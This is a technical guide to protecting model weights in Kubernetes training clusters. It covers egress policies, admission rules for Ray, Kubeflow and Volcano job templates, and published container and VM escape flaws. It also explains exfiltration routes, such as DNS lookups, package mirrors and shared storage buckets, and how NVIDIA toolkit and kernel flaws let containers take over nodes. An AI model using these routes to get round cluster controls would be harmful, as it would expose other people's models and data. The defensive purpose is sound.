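According to Cilium's *Layer 3 Policies*, Cilium enforces a domain-name rule by intercepting the answer when a pod looks up an allowed name, then allowing connections to the addresses in that answer. The filter compares only addresses, so it can't separate two sites that share one. Google Cloud's *Control Pod egress traffic using FQDN network policies* says that a rule allowing `compute.googleapis.com` also opens Google's other cloud APIs, because they share a range of addresses. A pod allowed to manage virtual machines could then reach the storage service as well. Google's domain rules can only add to what ordinary network policies allow, so permission to create them needs the same protection as permission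 to create ordinary policies.

### Traffic that the policies miss

Most network plugins treat a host-network pod's traffic as coming from its node and ignore the pod's labels, so `weights-peers` has no effect on it. Traffic between a pod and its own node is always allowed. A host-network pod on the node running Alice's job could therefore connect to the job and forward what it receives. Refusing `hostNetwork` in training namespaces doesn't prevent this if another team can start such a pod on the same node. Clusters that need host networking for training have to filter traffic at a firewall outside the nodes.

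Kubernetes defines network policies only for TCP, UDP and SCTP, so whether a deny-all policy blocks other traffic, such as ping, depends on the network plugin. The policies usually don't filter RDMA traffic, because it bypasses the kernel, where most plugins do their filtering. InfiniBand has no path to the internet unless a site builds one, so the main danger is that a job could send weights to another machine in the cluster that does have outside access. Partitions in the RDMA network, which the job specification doesn't control, have to block connections between the job and such machines.

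A pod that can reach only the cluster's DNS server can still send data out through name lookups. The server forwards lookups of outside names, and a program can put data in those names. Each name has room for about 140 bytes of data, so at 1,000 lookups a second a 140-gigabyte model would take about 12 days to send, but a storage key would take less than a second. Google's domain rules don't restrict lookups. Cilium's *Layer 7 Policies* describes rules that limit which names a pod may look up, and a training job usually needs only names inside the cluster.

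The largest gap in egress limits is probably the destinations they permit. If a job is allowed to connect to a public object store to download its base model, it may also be able to upload that model to an outsider's bucket there, using credentials that came with the code. The address is the same for both. Some cloud providers let an administrator route storage traffic through a private endpoint that accepts only named buckets or accounts, which blocks such uploads if the job can't reach the store any other way.

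A job can also leak weights through a package mirror. If the mirror accepts uploads, the job can publish the weights as a package. If the mirror fetches missing packages from the internet on request, the job can hide data in the package names it requests, much as it can in DNS queries. A read-only mirror that administrators fill in advance avoids both problems.

Commands such as `kubectl exec` and `kubectl cp` copy files out through the API server and the kubelet, so network policies don't stop them. Changing a policy may also not stop a transfer already under way, because the effect on open connections depends on the network plugin. If an administrator suspects a job, they should delete its pods as well as tighten its policy.

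*Inside Job* (Bufalino, Martin-Navarro and colleagues, 2025) checks published applications for misconfigurations, including missing network policies and host networking.

### Limiting the rate

Some jobs need a route out of the cluster. Limiting the bandwidth of that route can't stop a theft of the weights but can make it take longer. A one-terabyte checkpoint is 8 trillion bits, so copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second and a little over nine days at 10 megabits per second.

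| What leaves | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large checkpoint | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 9.3 days |
| Alice's base model | 140 GB | 2 minutes | 31 hours |
| The same model, compressed to 4 bits per weight | 35 GB | 28 seconds | 8 hours |
| A small adapter that stores only the fine-tuning changes | 500 MB | Under a second | 7 minutes |

The extra time helps only if someone notices the transfer and stops it. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through the company's clusters over a weekend. In the 60 hours from Friday evening to Monday morning, a 10-megabit link can carry 270 gigabytes, almost twice the size of Alice's base model. The limit would have to be about 5 megabits per second to keep that model from leaving in 60 hours, and closer to 1 for the compressed copy. An alert on the total volume a job has sent helps more than a tighter limit. At 10 megabits per second,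 an alert set at 10 gigabytes would fire after about two hours.

Administrators also have to decide where to apply the limit. Some network plugins support a pod annotation, `kubernetes.io/egress-bandwidth: 10M`, which an admission rule can require. But this limit applies to each pod separately, so a hundred pods that each send a different part of the one-terabyte checkpoint would finish in a little over two hours. It also slows traffic inside the cluster, so it would nearly stop a job that exchanges its training updates over TCP. A limit on the gateway between the cluster and the internet avoids both problems if it applies to the combined traffic of all pods.

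An egress limit burdens jobs that save their checkpoints outside the cluster. Saving 140 gigabytes every hour needs more than 300 megabits per second. The limit affects most downloads much less, since they send little data out. Exempting a public object store would help jobs that save checkpoints there, but it would also let a thief copy weights out quickly through the same store. It is safer to save checkpoints inside the cluster and copy finished models out through a separate service that only a few people can start and that logs every file.

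## Checking the pod templates inside Kubeflow, KubeRay and Volcano jobs

Most of the rules so far check pods, and a few check plain Jobs. Training teams often submit a custom resource instead, such as a RayCluster, and an operator creates the pods from the templates inside it. The rules on pods still apply, but any refusal goes to the operator instead of Alice, and the pod requests don't include her name. An administrator who wants to warn Alice of a mistake, or limit which accounts she may use, has to check the object she submits.

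### Where each object keeps its templates

KubeRay has four resource types that lead to pods. In Ray's field reference for version 1.7.0, a RayCluster has one template for its head pod, which coordinates the work, and one for each group of worker pods. The other three types contain a whole RayCluster specification, so the same template paths appear deeper inside them.

Kubeflow's current job type is the TrainJob. It refers to a runtime, a reusable template that an administrator usually prepares. Kubeflow turns the TrainJob and the runtime into a JobSet, a Kubernetes type that groups several Jobs. Volcano, a batch scheduler for Kubernetes, has its own Job type with a pod template for each task.

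| Object | Path to the pod templates |
|---|---|
| RayCluster | `spec.headGroupSpec.template`, `spec.workerGroupSpecs[].template` |
| RayJob | The RayCluster paths under `spec.rayClusterSpec`; also `spec.submitterPodTemplate` |
| RayService | The RayCluster paths under `spec.rayClusterConfig` |
| RayCronJob | The RayJob paths under `spec.jobTemplate` |
| TrainJob | `spec.runtimePatches[].trainingRuntimeSpec`, then `.template.spec.replicatedJobs[].template.spec.template` |
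| TrainingRuntime, ClusterTrainingRuntime | `spec.template.spec.replicatedJobs[].template.spec.template` |
| PyTorchJob (older) | `spec.pytorchReplicaSpecs.Master.template` and `.Worker.template` |
| Volcano Job | `spec.tasks[].template` |

The TrainJob's path is long because it runs through a JobSet and a Job before it reaches the pod. If Alice wanted her TrainJob to run under the `evaluator` account, she would write:

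```yaml
spec:
  runtimeRef: {name: pytorch-distributed-gpu}
  runtimePatches:
  - manager: trainer.kubeflow.org/kubeflow-sdk
    trainingRuntimeSpec:
      template:                      # the JobSet
        spec:
          replicatedJobs:
          - name: node
            template:                # the Job
              spec:
                template:            # the pod
                  spec:
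                    serviceAccountName: evaluator
```

According to Kubeflow's *Runtime Patches*, patches can also add claims and choose nodes. They can't change the training container's image, command or resources, which have their own fields under `spec.trainer`. Different programs can add patches under their own `manager` names, but the name is plain text, so rules shouldn't rely on it. Users can change some patches while a TrainJob is suspended, so rules have to cover updates too. In older releases the field is named `podTemplateOverrides`, so a cluster that may run one needs rules that check both names.

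Kubeflow now lists PyTorchJob under its legacy operator, along with separate types for other frameworks, such as TFJob and MPIJob. A rule that covers only PyTorchJob would not stop a submitter from putting the same pod template in a TFJob. Volcano's kind is also called Job, but it belongs to the API group `batch.volcano.sh`, so a rule on Jobs in the `batch` group doesn't match it.

Some fields outside the pod templates also change the pods. A Volcano Job can list volume claims in `spec.volumes`, and the controller mounts them in every task's pods. In a RayCluster, the operator adds an autoscaler container to the head pod, and `autoscalerOptions` sets its image, command and environment, including variables loaded from Secrets. A submitter can also name an existing claim in `gcsFaultToleranceOptions`, and the operator mounts it in the head pod.

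KubeRay's new `networkPolicy` field lets a job's submitter write egress rules, which the operator turns into network policies. Since network policies can only add permissions, Alice could use the field to open a route out of `team-a` without permission to create network policies herself. *Introducing KubeRay v1.6 and v1.7* (2026), from Anyscale, the company behind Ray, describes this field and the claim for the head pod as alpha features that are off by default. Administrators should restrict who may set them before turning them on.

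### A job that stalls without an error

When someone creates a forbidden pod directly, they see the refusal at once. Arrikto's *Manage Security Policies With Kyverno*, a guide to an older Kubeflow distribution, shows the command line printing the broken rule and the path of the offending field. If a RayCluster contains the same settings, the API server accepts the RayCluster and refuses only its pods, as it does with a plain Job. An earlier version of Kyverno's documentation, *Auto-Gen Rules for Pod Controllers*, calls such refusals "hidden" errors.

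Alice then has to work out why nothing is running. In *Ray Serve on Openshift*, a post on Ray's forum, a user found in the cluster's events that the API server had refused the head pod because its service account didn't exist. Red Hat's *Troubleshooting common problems with distributed workloads for users* lists insufficient resources as a possible cause when a Ray cluster's pods aren't running. A refused pod produces the same symptom, so Alice could spend a day waiting for GPUs that are already free.

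It is worse if the API server refuses only some of the pods, because the admitted ones can hold GPUs while the job doesn't run. Suppose a PyTorchJob has a correct template for its master and a forbidden one for its workers. The master starts, takes eight GPUs and waits for workers that never arrive. A gang scheduler avoids this waste by starting a group of pods only when enough of them can run together. Volcano leaves the admitted pods pending if there are fewer than the job's `minAvailable`, so they hold no GPUs, but the job still doesn't run. A RayJob can wait in this state indefinitely unless the submitter sets `preRunningDeadlineSeconds`, after which KubeRay marks it as failed.

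Administrators may also loosen the rules to get stalled jobs running. In *Autoscaler issues with the K8 Operator*, another forum thread, a cluster with pod security policies ran the Ray operator but none of its head or worker pods. The user fixed this by letting every service account in the cluster use a permissive policy in the `ray` namespace.

### Why warnings and automatic rules miss custom resources

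Pod Security Admission's `warn` and `audit` modes check the templates in built-in types but not those in custom resources. Kubernetes included templates because few users create pods themselves, so warnings on pods alone would rarely reach users. The design proposal suggests that custom types refer to a separate PodTemplate object, which the controller does check, instead of containing a template. RayClusters, training runtimes and Volcano Jobs all contain their templates. When pods created from these templates fail the `warn` level, the API server returns the warning to the controller that requested the pods.

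Policy engines have a similar gap. Kyverno's *Auto-Gen Rules* explains that a rule written for pods also produces rules for Deployments, Jobs and other built-in types, and that an administrator can include a custom resource by naming it in an annotation. However, the generated rules in Kyverno's examples look for the pod template at `spec.template` (or, for a CronJob, at the path to its Job's template). A RayCluster has no pod template there, so naming it in the annotation is unlikely to help. Kyverno also generates no rules if the original rule selects pods by name, label or annotation, so adding a label filter can turn off the early check even for plain Jobs.

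The same applies to Kyverno's newer policy type, ValidatingPolicy, which became stable in version 1.17 according to heise online's *CEL Policies in Kyverno 1.17 Production Ready, Legacy APIs Deprecated*. Each ValidatingPolicy lists the types it covers, and the example in Kyverno's *validating policy* lists four built-in types.

Gatekeeper, another policy engine, can cover some custom resources. Gatekeeper's *Validating Workload Resources using ExpansionTemplate* describes a beta feature that builds a temporary pod from an object's template and tests it against every rule for pods. The administrator supplies the object's type and the path to the template. This suits a RayCluster's head group but probably doesn't work for its worker groups, because they are a list and the setting takes a single path. The temporary pod also lacks anything that an operator or webhook adds later, unless the administrator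 writes extra rules to imitate those changes.

### The operator's name on the request

The KubeRay operator requests the pods of every RayCluster, just as the Job controller requests the pods of every Job. So a rule that lets only two people use `evaluator`, or only one team mount `base-checkpoint`, can't work on these pods. Gatekeeper's temporary pods don't solve this because, according to its documentation, rules about the requesting user don't work accurately on them.

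Sometimes the submitter's name is lost before the pods are created. When Alice submits a RayJob, the operator creates the RayCluster as well as the pods, so neither request carries her name. A TrainJob passes through three controllers, which create the JobSet, the Jobs and the pods in turn. A rule that depends on who submitted a job therefore has to check the object that person created.

As with the built-in controllers, exempting the operator from pod rules would also exempt everyone who can submit work to it, in every namespace it serves. An administrator may be tempted to do this because the operator runs trusted code and its refused requests fill the logs.

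### Running KubeRay under the restricted level

Ray pods don't need an exemption from the restricted Pod Security Standard. Ray's *Pod Security* tests them in a namespace that enforces this standard, starting with a sample RayCluster that has no security settings. The API server accepts the RayCluster, but no pod appears because, according to the audit log, the container `ray-head` must set `allowPrivilegeEscalation` to false.

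The guide then creates a RayCluster with the settings that the `restricted` level requires. One head pod and one worker start, a small XGBoost training script succeeds, and `pip` can still install a package inside the head pod. The guide dates from Kubernetes 1.24 to 1.26 and doesn't test GPUs or RDMA, but it shows that Ray itself runs without extra privileges.

The guide also installs the operator in the same namespace as the Ray clusters. Anyone who submits a RayCluster there could name the operator's service account in a template and so gain its permission to create pods and other objects. Administrators should therefore install the operator in its own namespace.

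Containers that the operator adds need the same security settings. With autoscaling on, KubeRay adds a container to the head pod and takes its security settings from `autoscalerOptions.securityContext`, not from the template. KubeRay 1.7 can also add a container that uploads logs, but the options for that container have no field for security settings. An administrator should test log uploading in a restricted namespace before offering it.

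### The example job as a RayCluster

Here is Alice's fine-tuning job as a RayCluster, with the settings from earlier sections. The names that begin with `&` mark blocks that the worker template reuses:

```yaml
apiVersion: ray.io/v1
kind: RayCluster
metadata: {name: finetune, namespace: team-a}
spec:
  rayVersion: "2.56.1"
  authOptions: {mode: token}
  headGroupSpec:
    rayStartParams: {num-cpus: "0"}      # no training work on the head
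    template:
      metadata: &meta
        labels: {example.com/egress: weights}
      spec:
        serviceAccountName: finetune
        automountServiceAccountToken: false
        securityContext: &pod
          runAsNonRoot: true
          runAsUser: 20017
          runAsGroup: 20017
          supplementalGroupsPolicy: Strict
          seccompProfile: {type: RuntimeDefault}
        containers:
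        - name: ray-head
          image: &image registry.example/ray-train@sha256:...
          resources: {limits: {cpu: 4, memory: 16Gi}}
          securityContext: &ctr
            allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
            capabilities: {drop: ["ALL"]}
  workerGroupSpecs:
  - groupName: gpu
    replicas: 4
    minReplicas: 4
    maxReplicas: 4
    rayStartParams: {}
    template:
      metadata: *meta
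      spec:
        serviceAccountName: finetune
        automountServiceAccountToken: false
        securityContext: *pod
        containers:
        - name: ray-worker
          image: *image
          resources:
            limits:
              cpu: 64
              memory: 512Gi
              nvidia.com/gpu: 8
              example.com/rdma: 1
          securityContext: *ctr
          volumeMounts:
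          - {name: base, mountPath: /base, readOnly: true}
          - {name: out, mountPath: /out}
        volumes:
        - name: base
          persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: base-checkpoint, readOnly: true}
        - name: out
          persistentVolumeClaim: {claimName: finetune-output}
```

Only the workers mount the checkpoint. Ray's published images come with their own user, so the team may need to rebuild the image to run as user 20017. The `torchrun` command is gone because Alice sends her training script to the cluster after the cluster starts, and admission control never checks that script.

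#### Checking the RayCluster

The first policy applies to the RayCluster, while the request still carries Alice's name:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: raycluster-submitter
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: ["ray.io"]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE", "UPDATE"]
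      resources: ["rayclusters"]
  variables:
  - name: pods
    expression: >-
      [object.spec.headGroupSpec.template]
      + object.spec.?workerGroupSpecs.orValue([]).map(g, g.template)
  - name: account
    expression: >-
      object.spec.headGroupSpec.template.spec
      .?serviceAccountName.orValue('default')
  validations:
  - message: "All pods must use one account, set in serviceAccountName."
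    expression: >-
      variables.pods.all(p, !has(p.spec.serviceAccount)
      && p.spec.?serviceAccountName.orValue('default') == variables.account)
  - message: "You may not run pods under this service account."
    expression: >-
      (request.operation == 'UPDATE' && object.spec == oldObject.spec)
      || authorizer.group('').resource('serviceaccounts')
      .namespace(request.namespace).name(variables.account)
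      .check('use').allowed()
  - message: "Templates may not use hostPath volumes or Secrets."
    expression: >-
      variables.pods.all(p,
      p.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v,
      !has(v.hostPath) && !has(v.secret)
      && v.?projected.?sources.orValue([]).all(s, !has(s.secret)))
      && (p.spec.containers + p.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])).all(c,
      c.?envFrom.orValue([]).all(f, !has(f.secretRef))
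      && c.?env.orValue([]).all(e, !has(e.valueFrom)
      || !has(e.valueFrom.secretKeyRef))))
  - message: "This option changes pods or policies outside the templates."
    expression: >-
      !object.spec.?enableInTreeAutoscaling.orValue(false)
      && !has(object.spec.autoscalerOptions)
      && !has(object.spec.historyServerOptions)
      && !has(object.spec.gcsFaultToleranceOptions)
      && !has(object.spec.networkPolicy)
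      && !object.spec.?authOptions.?secretName.hasValue()
```

If Alice changes the account to `evaluator`, Kubernetes refuses the RayCluster as soon as she submits it, unless an administrator has granted her the `use` permission on that account. The rule requires one account for the whole cluster because Kubernetes limits how much computation each expression can use, which leaves room for only two authorization checks. A similar check on the `persistentvolumeclaims` resource can cover claims.

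A colleague with permission to edit RayClusters could change the image in Alice's cluster and run code under her account, so the submitter check also applies to updates that change the specification. Kueue and Ray's autoscaler also edit RayClusters, so a cluster that uses either one needs an exception limited to the fields that tool changes.

The `hostPath` check adapts an expression that Kyverno (2024) published for Deployments, with RayCluster paths in place of `spec.template`. It duplicates a check on pods, but gives Alice an immediate error instead of a stalled cluster. Copying every pod rule into the template policy would give immediate errors for all mistakes, but administrators would have to keep two copies consistent for each type. Copying only the rules that people break often is more practical.

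#### Checking every pod again

The policies from earlier sections already check each pod's account, claims, user ID, devices and network label, whoever requests it. They catch what the RayCluster policy does not check, such as an `example.com/egress: general` label that Alice adds through a worker group's own `labels` field. They also apply to containers that the operator adds, and to new pods from RayClusters that were created before the rules.

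One more policy is necessary, because Alice could avoid the check on RayClusters by creating a pod directly or through a Deployment:

```yaml
apiVersion: admissionregistration.k8s.io/v1
kind: ValidatingAdmissionPolicy
metadata:
  name: training-pod-source
spec:
  failurePolicy: Fail
  matchConstraints:
    resourceRules:
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["CREATE"]
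      resources: ["pods"]
    - apiGroups: [""]
      apiVersions: ["v1"]
      operations: ["UPDATE"]
      resources: ["pods/ephemeralcontainers"]
  variables:
  - name: ray
    expression: >-
      request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:kuberay-system:kuberay-operator'
  - name: ctrs
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE'
      ? object.spec.?ephemeralContainers.orValue([])
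      : object.spec.containers + object.spec.?initContainers.orValue([])
  validations:
  - message: "Only approved controllers may create pods here."
    expression: >-
      request.operation == 'UPDATE' || variables.ray
      || request.userInfo.username ==
      'system:serviceaccount:kube-system:job-controller'
  - message: "Training pods may not load Secrets."
    expression: >-
      object.spec.?volumes.orValue([]).all(v, !has(v.secret)
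      && v.?projected.?sources.orValue([]).all(s, !has(s.secret)))
      && variables.ctrs.all(c,
      c.?envFrom.orValue([]).all(f, !has(f.secretRef))
      && c.?env.orValue([]).all(e, !has(e.valueFrom)
      || !has(e.valueFrom.secretKeyRef)
      || (variables.ray
      && e.valueFrom.secretKeyRef.key == 'auth_token')))
```

The check on Secrets replaces the storage policy's check, which would refuse every pod in this cluster. With `mode: token`, the operator creates a Secret that holds the Ray cluster's password and adds it to each container as an environment variable. The RayCluster policy refuses all Secrets in templates, so only the Secret the operator adds can reach a Ray pod. A single policy on pods couldn't distinguish that Secret from one that Alice had named in a template and that held another Ray cluster's password.

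Both policies need a binding to the training namespaces. The account names vary by installation, and some clusters run all built-in controllers under one name, `system:kube-controller-manager`.

#### Other types that lead to pods

With these policies in place, the API server refuses RayClusters that the operator creates for a RayJob or RayService, because the operator doesn't have the `use` permission. Before granting it, administrators need to add an equivalent check on each type that leads to a RayCluster, or make sure that submitters can't create that type. A RayJob can also select a running Ray cluster, so its check should refuse `clusterSelector`.

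The check on plain Jobs from the section on service accounts refuses the Jobs behind a TrainJob, because the JobSet controller creates them. Granting that controller `use` is safe only if rules cover TrainJobs and submitters can't create JobSets directly. The TrainJob rule should check the service account in every patch and accept only runtimes that administrators control. Otherwise Alice could put `evaluator` in her own runtime, and her TrainJob would contain only the runtime's name.

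For Volcano, an administrator can write the submitter check against `spec.tasks[].template` and add Volcano's controller to the list of accounts that may create pods. Volcano can also create Jobs from a separate JobTemplate object, so JobTemplate also needs a check or a ban. The simplest way to block types that nobody in `team-a` uses is to leave them out of the submitters' role.

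## Laboratory tests: escapes from ordinary GPU containers and filters on specification fields

Alice's hardened job drops its capabilities, runs as an ordinary user and mounts nothing from its node, so the rules in the earlier sections accept it. But between 2024 and 2026, researchers took over nodes from GPU containers whose specifications set no dangerous fields. Some exploited the software that attaches GPUs, and others the Linux kernel. Other researchers tested a filter on specification fields and measured what leaks between two jobs on one GPU.

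### Three flaws in NVIDIA's Container Toolkit

NVIDIA's toolkit adds the node's driver files to a GPU container as it starts. Part of this work runs as root on the node, handles files from the container's image, and happens before the container's own restrictions apply. A malicious image could exploit it in three ways:

| Flaw | Score out of 10 | Affected toolkit versions | Affected settings | Fixed in |
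|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | 9.0 | Up to 1.16.1 | Default configuration, but not CDI | 1.16.2, incompletely |
| CVE-2025-23359 | 8.3 | Up to 1.17.3 | The same library feature as the first flaw | 1.17.4 |
| CVE-2025-23266 | 9.0 | Up to 1.17.7 | CDI only before 1.17.5, all modes from 1.17.5 | 1.17.8 |

Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, found the first flaw. The toolkit checked which files it was about to mount, then mounted them, and a crafted image could change what the paths pointed to between the two steps. The container then received the node's whole file system. The mount was read-only, but Wiz's researchers used it to connect to the container runtime's socket, start a privileged container and gain full control of the node.

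NVIDIA's first patch could be bypassed. NVIDIA's security team noticed this, as did outside researchers, including Yupeng (2025) in *CVE-2025-23359* and Trend Micro in *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data*. By then AWS (2024) had moved its GPU node images to version 1.16.2, so customers who had updated promptly had to update again.

The third flaw was in a hook that the toolkit runs on the node. The hook accepted environment variables from the image, which could make it run the image's code as root. According to Wiz's *NVIDIAScape*, Wiz researchers reported the flaw at the Pwn2Own hacking contest in Berlin on 17 May 2025, and NVIDIA published its security bulletin on 15 July. MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), the flaw's entry in the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the GPU Operator as affected up to version 25.3.0. Wiz's post also lists 25.3.1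 as affected, but The Hacker News gives that as the fixed version.

Changing how GPUs reach containers would not have avoided all three flaws. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* confirms that the first didn't affect clusters using CDI, but older toolkits were vulnerable to the third only in CDI mode. Administrators therefore need to track the toolkit's version on every GPU node, including nodes built from a provider's image. They can disable the faulty hook on nodes that can't be updated yet by setting `disable-cuda-compat-lib-hook` to true in the toolkit's configuration file.

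None of the attacks needed privileged mode, an added capability or a `hostPath` volume. Some of Alice's settings might still have reduced the damage from the first two flaws. A process running as user 20017 could normally read only host files that are open to all users, such as a shared model cache. This is an inference from the documented rules, because Wiz demonstrated its attacks with Docker, not with a pod at the restricted level. The user ID would not have helped against the third flaw, because the attacker's code ran in the hook, not in the container.

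Image checks are more useful here than checks on the specification. Wiz's attacks all started from an image that the attacker had prepared, and a cluster that accepts only signed images would reject one from outside. This protection is weak if submitters can have any image built and signed without review.

### What the researchers reached from the node

In the conference talk *Breaking Out Of The AI Cage*, Ben-Sasson and Riancho (2025), two researchers at Wiz, describe using the first flaw against two commercial services. At Replicate, which runs AI models for its customers, they uploaded a model whose container escaped to the node, where they found the password to a central database that held the queue of customers' requests. An attacker with that password could have read and tampered with other customers' prompts and the models' answers.

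At DigitalOcean's Paperspace service, the researchers found Kubernetes credentials on the node. The credentials worked across a cluster of more than 700 nodes and could be used to reach other customers' models, source code and secrets. The researchers reported both cases and worked with the companies on fixes.

Wiz recommends adding at least one stronger barrier to containers, such as a virtual machine. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an escape gives control of that machine instead of a node that several customers share. But at both companies, the researchers reached other customers through credentials stored on the node, and a virtual machine holding the same credentials would have given them the same access. A provider that relies on virtual machines also has to keep shared passwords and cluster-wide credentials out of them. Wiz found other cloud providers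 where the flaw allowed a full takeover of a Kubernetes cluster shared by several customers.

### Linux kernel flaws in 2026

Even with a current toolkit, all ordinary containers on a node share its kernel. Researchers found many kernel flaws in 2026, some of them with AI systems. In Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries*, the security company Depthfirst counts 5,976 published since the start of the year. That number overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers register almost any bug that might affect security, and few of these let a program leave its container. Depthfirst also sells AI security tools. Several of the flaws do matter for containers, though, and they differ in what an attacker needs:

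| Flaw | What an attacker needs | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-72018 | The NET_ADMIN capability over the whole node | Dropping all capabilities; `hostUsers: false` |
| Dirty Frag (CVE-2026-43284) | Certain network sockets, opened directly, through NET_ADMIN or in a new user namespace | Dropping capabilities and a seccomp profile, in part |
| Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300) | A kernel module called `espintcp` | Leaving the module off the node |
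| CVE-2026-80521 | Code running in a container | A kernel update |

Dropping capabilities closes the first route completely. XBOW, the company that found CVE-2026-72018, reported that the flaw gives root rights to an ordinary user who has NET_ADMIN, which Alice's job doesn't have. The baseline level also refuses pods that add NET_ADMIN. Some network tools and monitoring agents need it, so an attacker who takes over one of those pods could use the flaw.

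Dirty Frag is harder to block with pod settings because no Pod Security level checks which sockets a program opens. AWS's *"Dirty Frag" and other issues in Amazon Linux kernels* (2026) warns about systems where ordinary users can open the relevant sockets directly. A seccomp profile can block these sockets, but only if it is written to cover their types.

A program that creates its own user namespace holds every capability inside it, including NET_ADMIN over a new network namespace. An attacker can use these capabilities to reach kernel code that is normally closed to the program. The default seccomp profiles of common runtimes usually prevent this in containers without SYS_ADMIN, which is a good reason to require `RuntimeDefault`.

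A pod with `hostUsers: false` that keeps its capabilities can still use them on its own network, which may be enough to reach a flaw in the kernel's networking code. Administrators should therefore drop capabilities in these pods too. The separate user IDs protect the node only while the kernel enforces them. An attacker who can change the kernel's memory can get around them, so user namespaces are likely to help less against kernel flaws than against container runtime flaws.

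Some protection depends only on the node. AWS's bulletin on Fragnesia (2026) says Amazon Linux was not affected because it doesn't include the kernel module that the published attack uses. Administrators can remove modules their jobs don't need, but a job specification has no field for this.

Kernel updates take time to reach clusters. AWS published its Dirty Frag bulletin on 7 May 2026 and, in a later bulletin on this family of flaws, promised updated EKS node images by 19 May (AWS, 2026). Depthfirst disclosed CVE-2026-80521 in August and said weeks later that the current Ubuntu release still had no fix. Administrators normally have to reboot a node to update its kernel, which interrupts any training run on it. Alice's job would have to restart from its last saved checkpoint, so a team with a deadline has a reason to postpone the update.

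### Sandboxed runtimes and virtual machines

A submitter can choose a more isolated runtime, such as gVisor, through `runtimeClassName` if an administrator has installed it. Kata Containers, another such runtime, runs each pod in a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A cluster can use Firecracker, an open-source program from Amazon, to manage these virtual machines.

Wiz confirmed that CVE-2024-0132 also affected gVisor, a sandboxed runtime, because gVisor supports NVIDIA's toolkit, which could mount the node's files into the sandbox. The researchers' later step, taking over the node through the container runtime's socket, might not work in gVisor without changes. A sandbox therefore doesn't fully protect against flaws in a program that runs outside it.

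In October 2026, the security researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed PwnEscape, an escape from a Firecracker virtual machine to root on its host. According to iTnews, the flaw was in the host kernel's code for handling network packets from the virtual machine, not in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of Linux that runs virtual machines. Only updating and rebooting the host fixes it. His team used an AI model for much of the work and said this cost less than US$700.

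Yibelo ran Firecracker as root in the test, without the "jailer" that removes most of Firecracker's own rights in normal deployments. With the jailer, an attacker who took over Firecracker would still have had to get past those restrictions. AWS said that its EC2, Lambda and Fargate services were not affected.

Researchers have also found flaws in virtualization software. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* describes one in Firecracker that might let a root user in a virtual machine run code on the host, but only under additional conditions such as a custom kernel. Cybernews reports that Hyunwoo Kim found four flaws in KVM. Virtual machines still expose far less code to an attacker than the full Linux kernel does, and both Depthfirst and Wiz recommend them for untrusted work. The published escapes are a reason to update hosts quickly and keep Firecracker's jailer on, but they don't justify going back to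 ordinary containers.

Sandboxes suit some parts of a training cluster better than others. Work that handles outside data, such as converting datasets, often needs no GPU and can usually run in a virtual machine without much trouble. An administrator can give it a separate namespace and add this check to a policy on pods there:

```yaml
validations:
- message: "Pods in this namespace must run in a virtual machine."
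  expression: "object.spec.?runtimeClassName.orValue('') == 'kata'"
```

The device policy from the earlier section rejects every runtime class, so it shouldn't apply to this namespace. Only administrators should be able to create or change runtime classes, because the name `kata` is a label for whatever runtime the administrator has configured under it. GPU jobs are harder to move because, although Kata Containers can give a virtual machine a whole GPU, the GPU and RDMA setup needs testing first.

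A sandbox protects weights only from a job that would otherwise attack its node. If Alice's pod ran in a virtual machine, it would still mount any claim named in her specification and use its service account's cloud role. A `hostPath` volume would still bring the node's files into the virtual machine. The rules on those fields are just as necessary with a sandboxed runtime.

### KubeFence, a filter built from an application's own templates

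In the admission policies described earlier, an administrator writes the list of permitted values by hand. In *KubeFence*, Cesarano and Natella (2025) tested a way to produce such lists automatically. Their tool refuses every field that an application doesn't need, on the theory that flaws are often in features that few applications use.

They first checked this theory on 49 Kubernetes flaws published between July 2016 and December 2023. They ran 6,580 of the Kubernetes project's own tests and recorded which source code each test used. Only 29 tests ran code in files affected by a flaw, and these files involved only three of the 49 flaws. This fits the theory, although the project's tests may not use Kubernetes as real applications do.

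KubeFence gets its list of permitted fields from a Helm chart, a package of templates and default settings for installing an application:

1. It replaces most default settings with their type, such as "text" or "whole number". If the chart lists the valid options for a setting, it keeps that list. It fixes some security settings to a safe value, such as `runAsNonRoot: true`, even if the chart leaves them out.
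2. It makes several versions of the settings so that each listed option appears in at least one. For a database that can run alone or with replicas, it makes two.
3. It uses Helm to turn each version into complete Kubernetes objects.
4. It merges these objects into one list of permitted fields and values for each object type.

A proxy in front of the API server then compares each request with the list. It refuses any request that contains an unlisted field or a value that is not permitted, and logs the reason.

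The experiment covered five applications (PostgreSQL, Nginx, MLflow, RabbitMQ and SonarQube) on a two-node cluster running Kubernetes 1.28.6. Fifteen malicious settings were inserted, one at a time, into each application's normal objects. Eight came from known flaws and included privileged mode, host networking and `subPath` mounts, which attach part of a volume. The other seven were common misconfigurations, such as `hostPID`, `hostIPC`, extra capabilities and running as root.

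KubeFence blocked all 75 requests. Role-based access control, with permissions fitted to each application, blocked none.

Role-based access control never examines the contents of an object, so it could not have blocked any of them. A comparison with Pod Security Admission would have been more informative. Going by its published checks, the restricted level would refuse eight of the 15 settings and doesn't check the other seven, which include `subPath` mounts, missing resource limits and external addresses on a Service. KubeFence therefore adds protection beyond the built-in levels, but less than the comparison of 75 with zero suggests.

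Installing an application took 27 to 85 milliseconds (13 to 27 percent) longer with the proxy. Containers ran no slower, because the proxy handles only requests to the API.

For model weights, KubeFence's main weakness is that it often checks only the type of a value. If a chart lets users set the name of a volume claim, the list may permit any text there. Alice could then replace `base-checkpoint` with another team member's claim, and the filter would accept it. None of the 15 test settings used someone else's claim, service account or user ID. An administrator would still need the lists of permitted claims and accounts described earlier.

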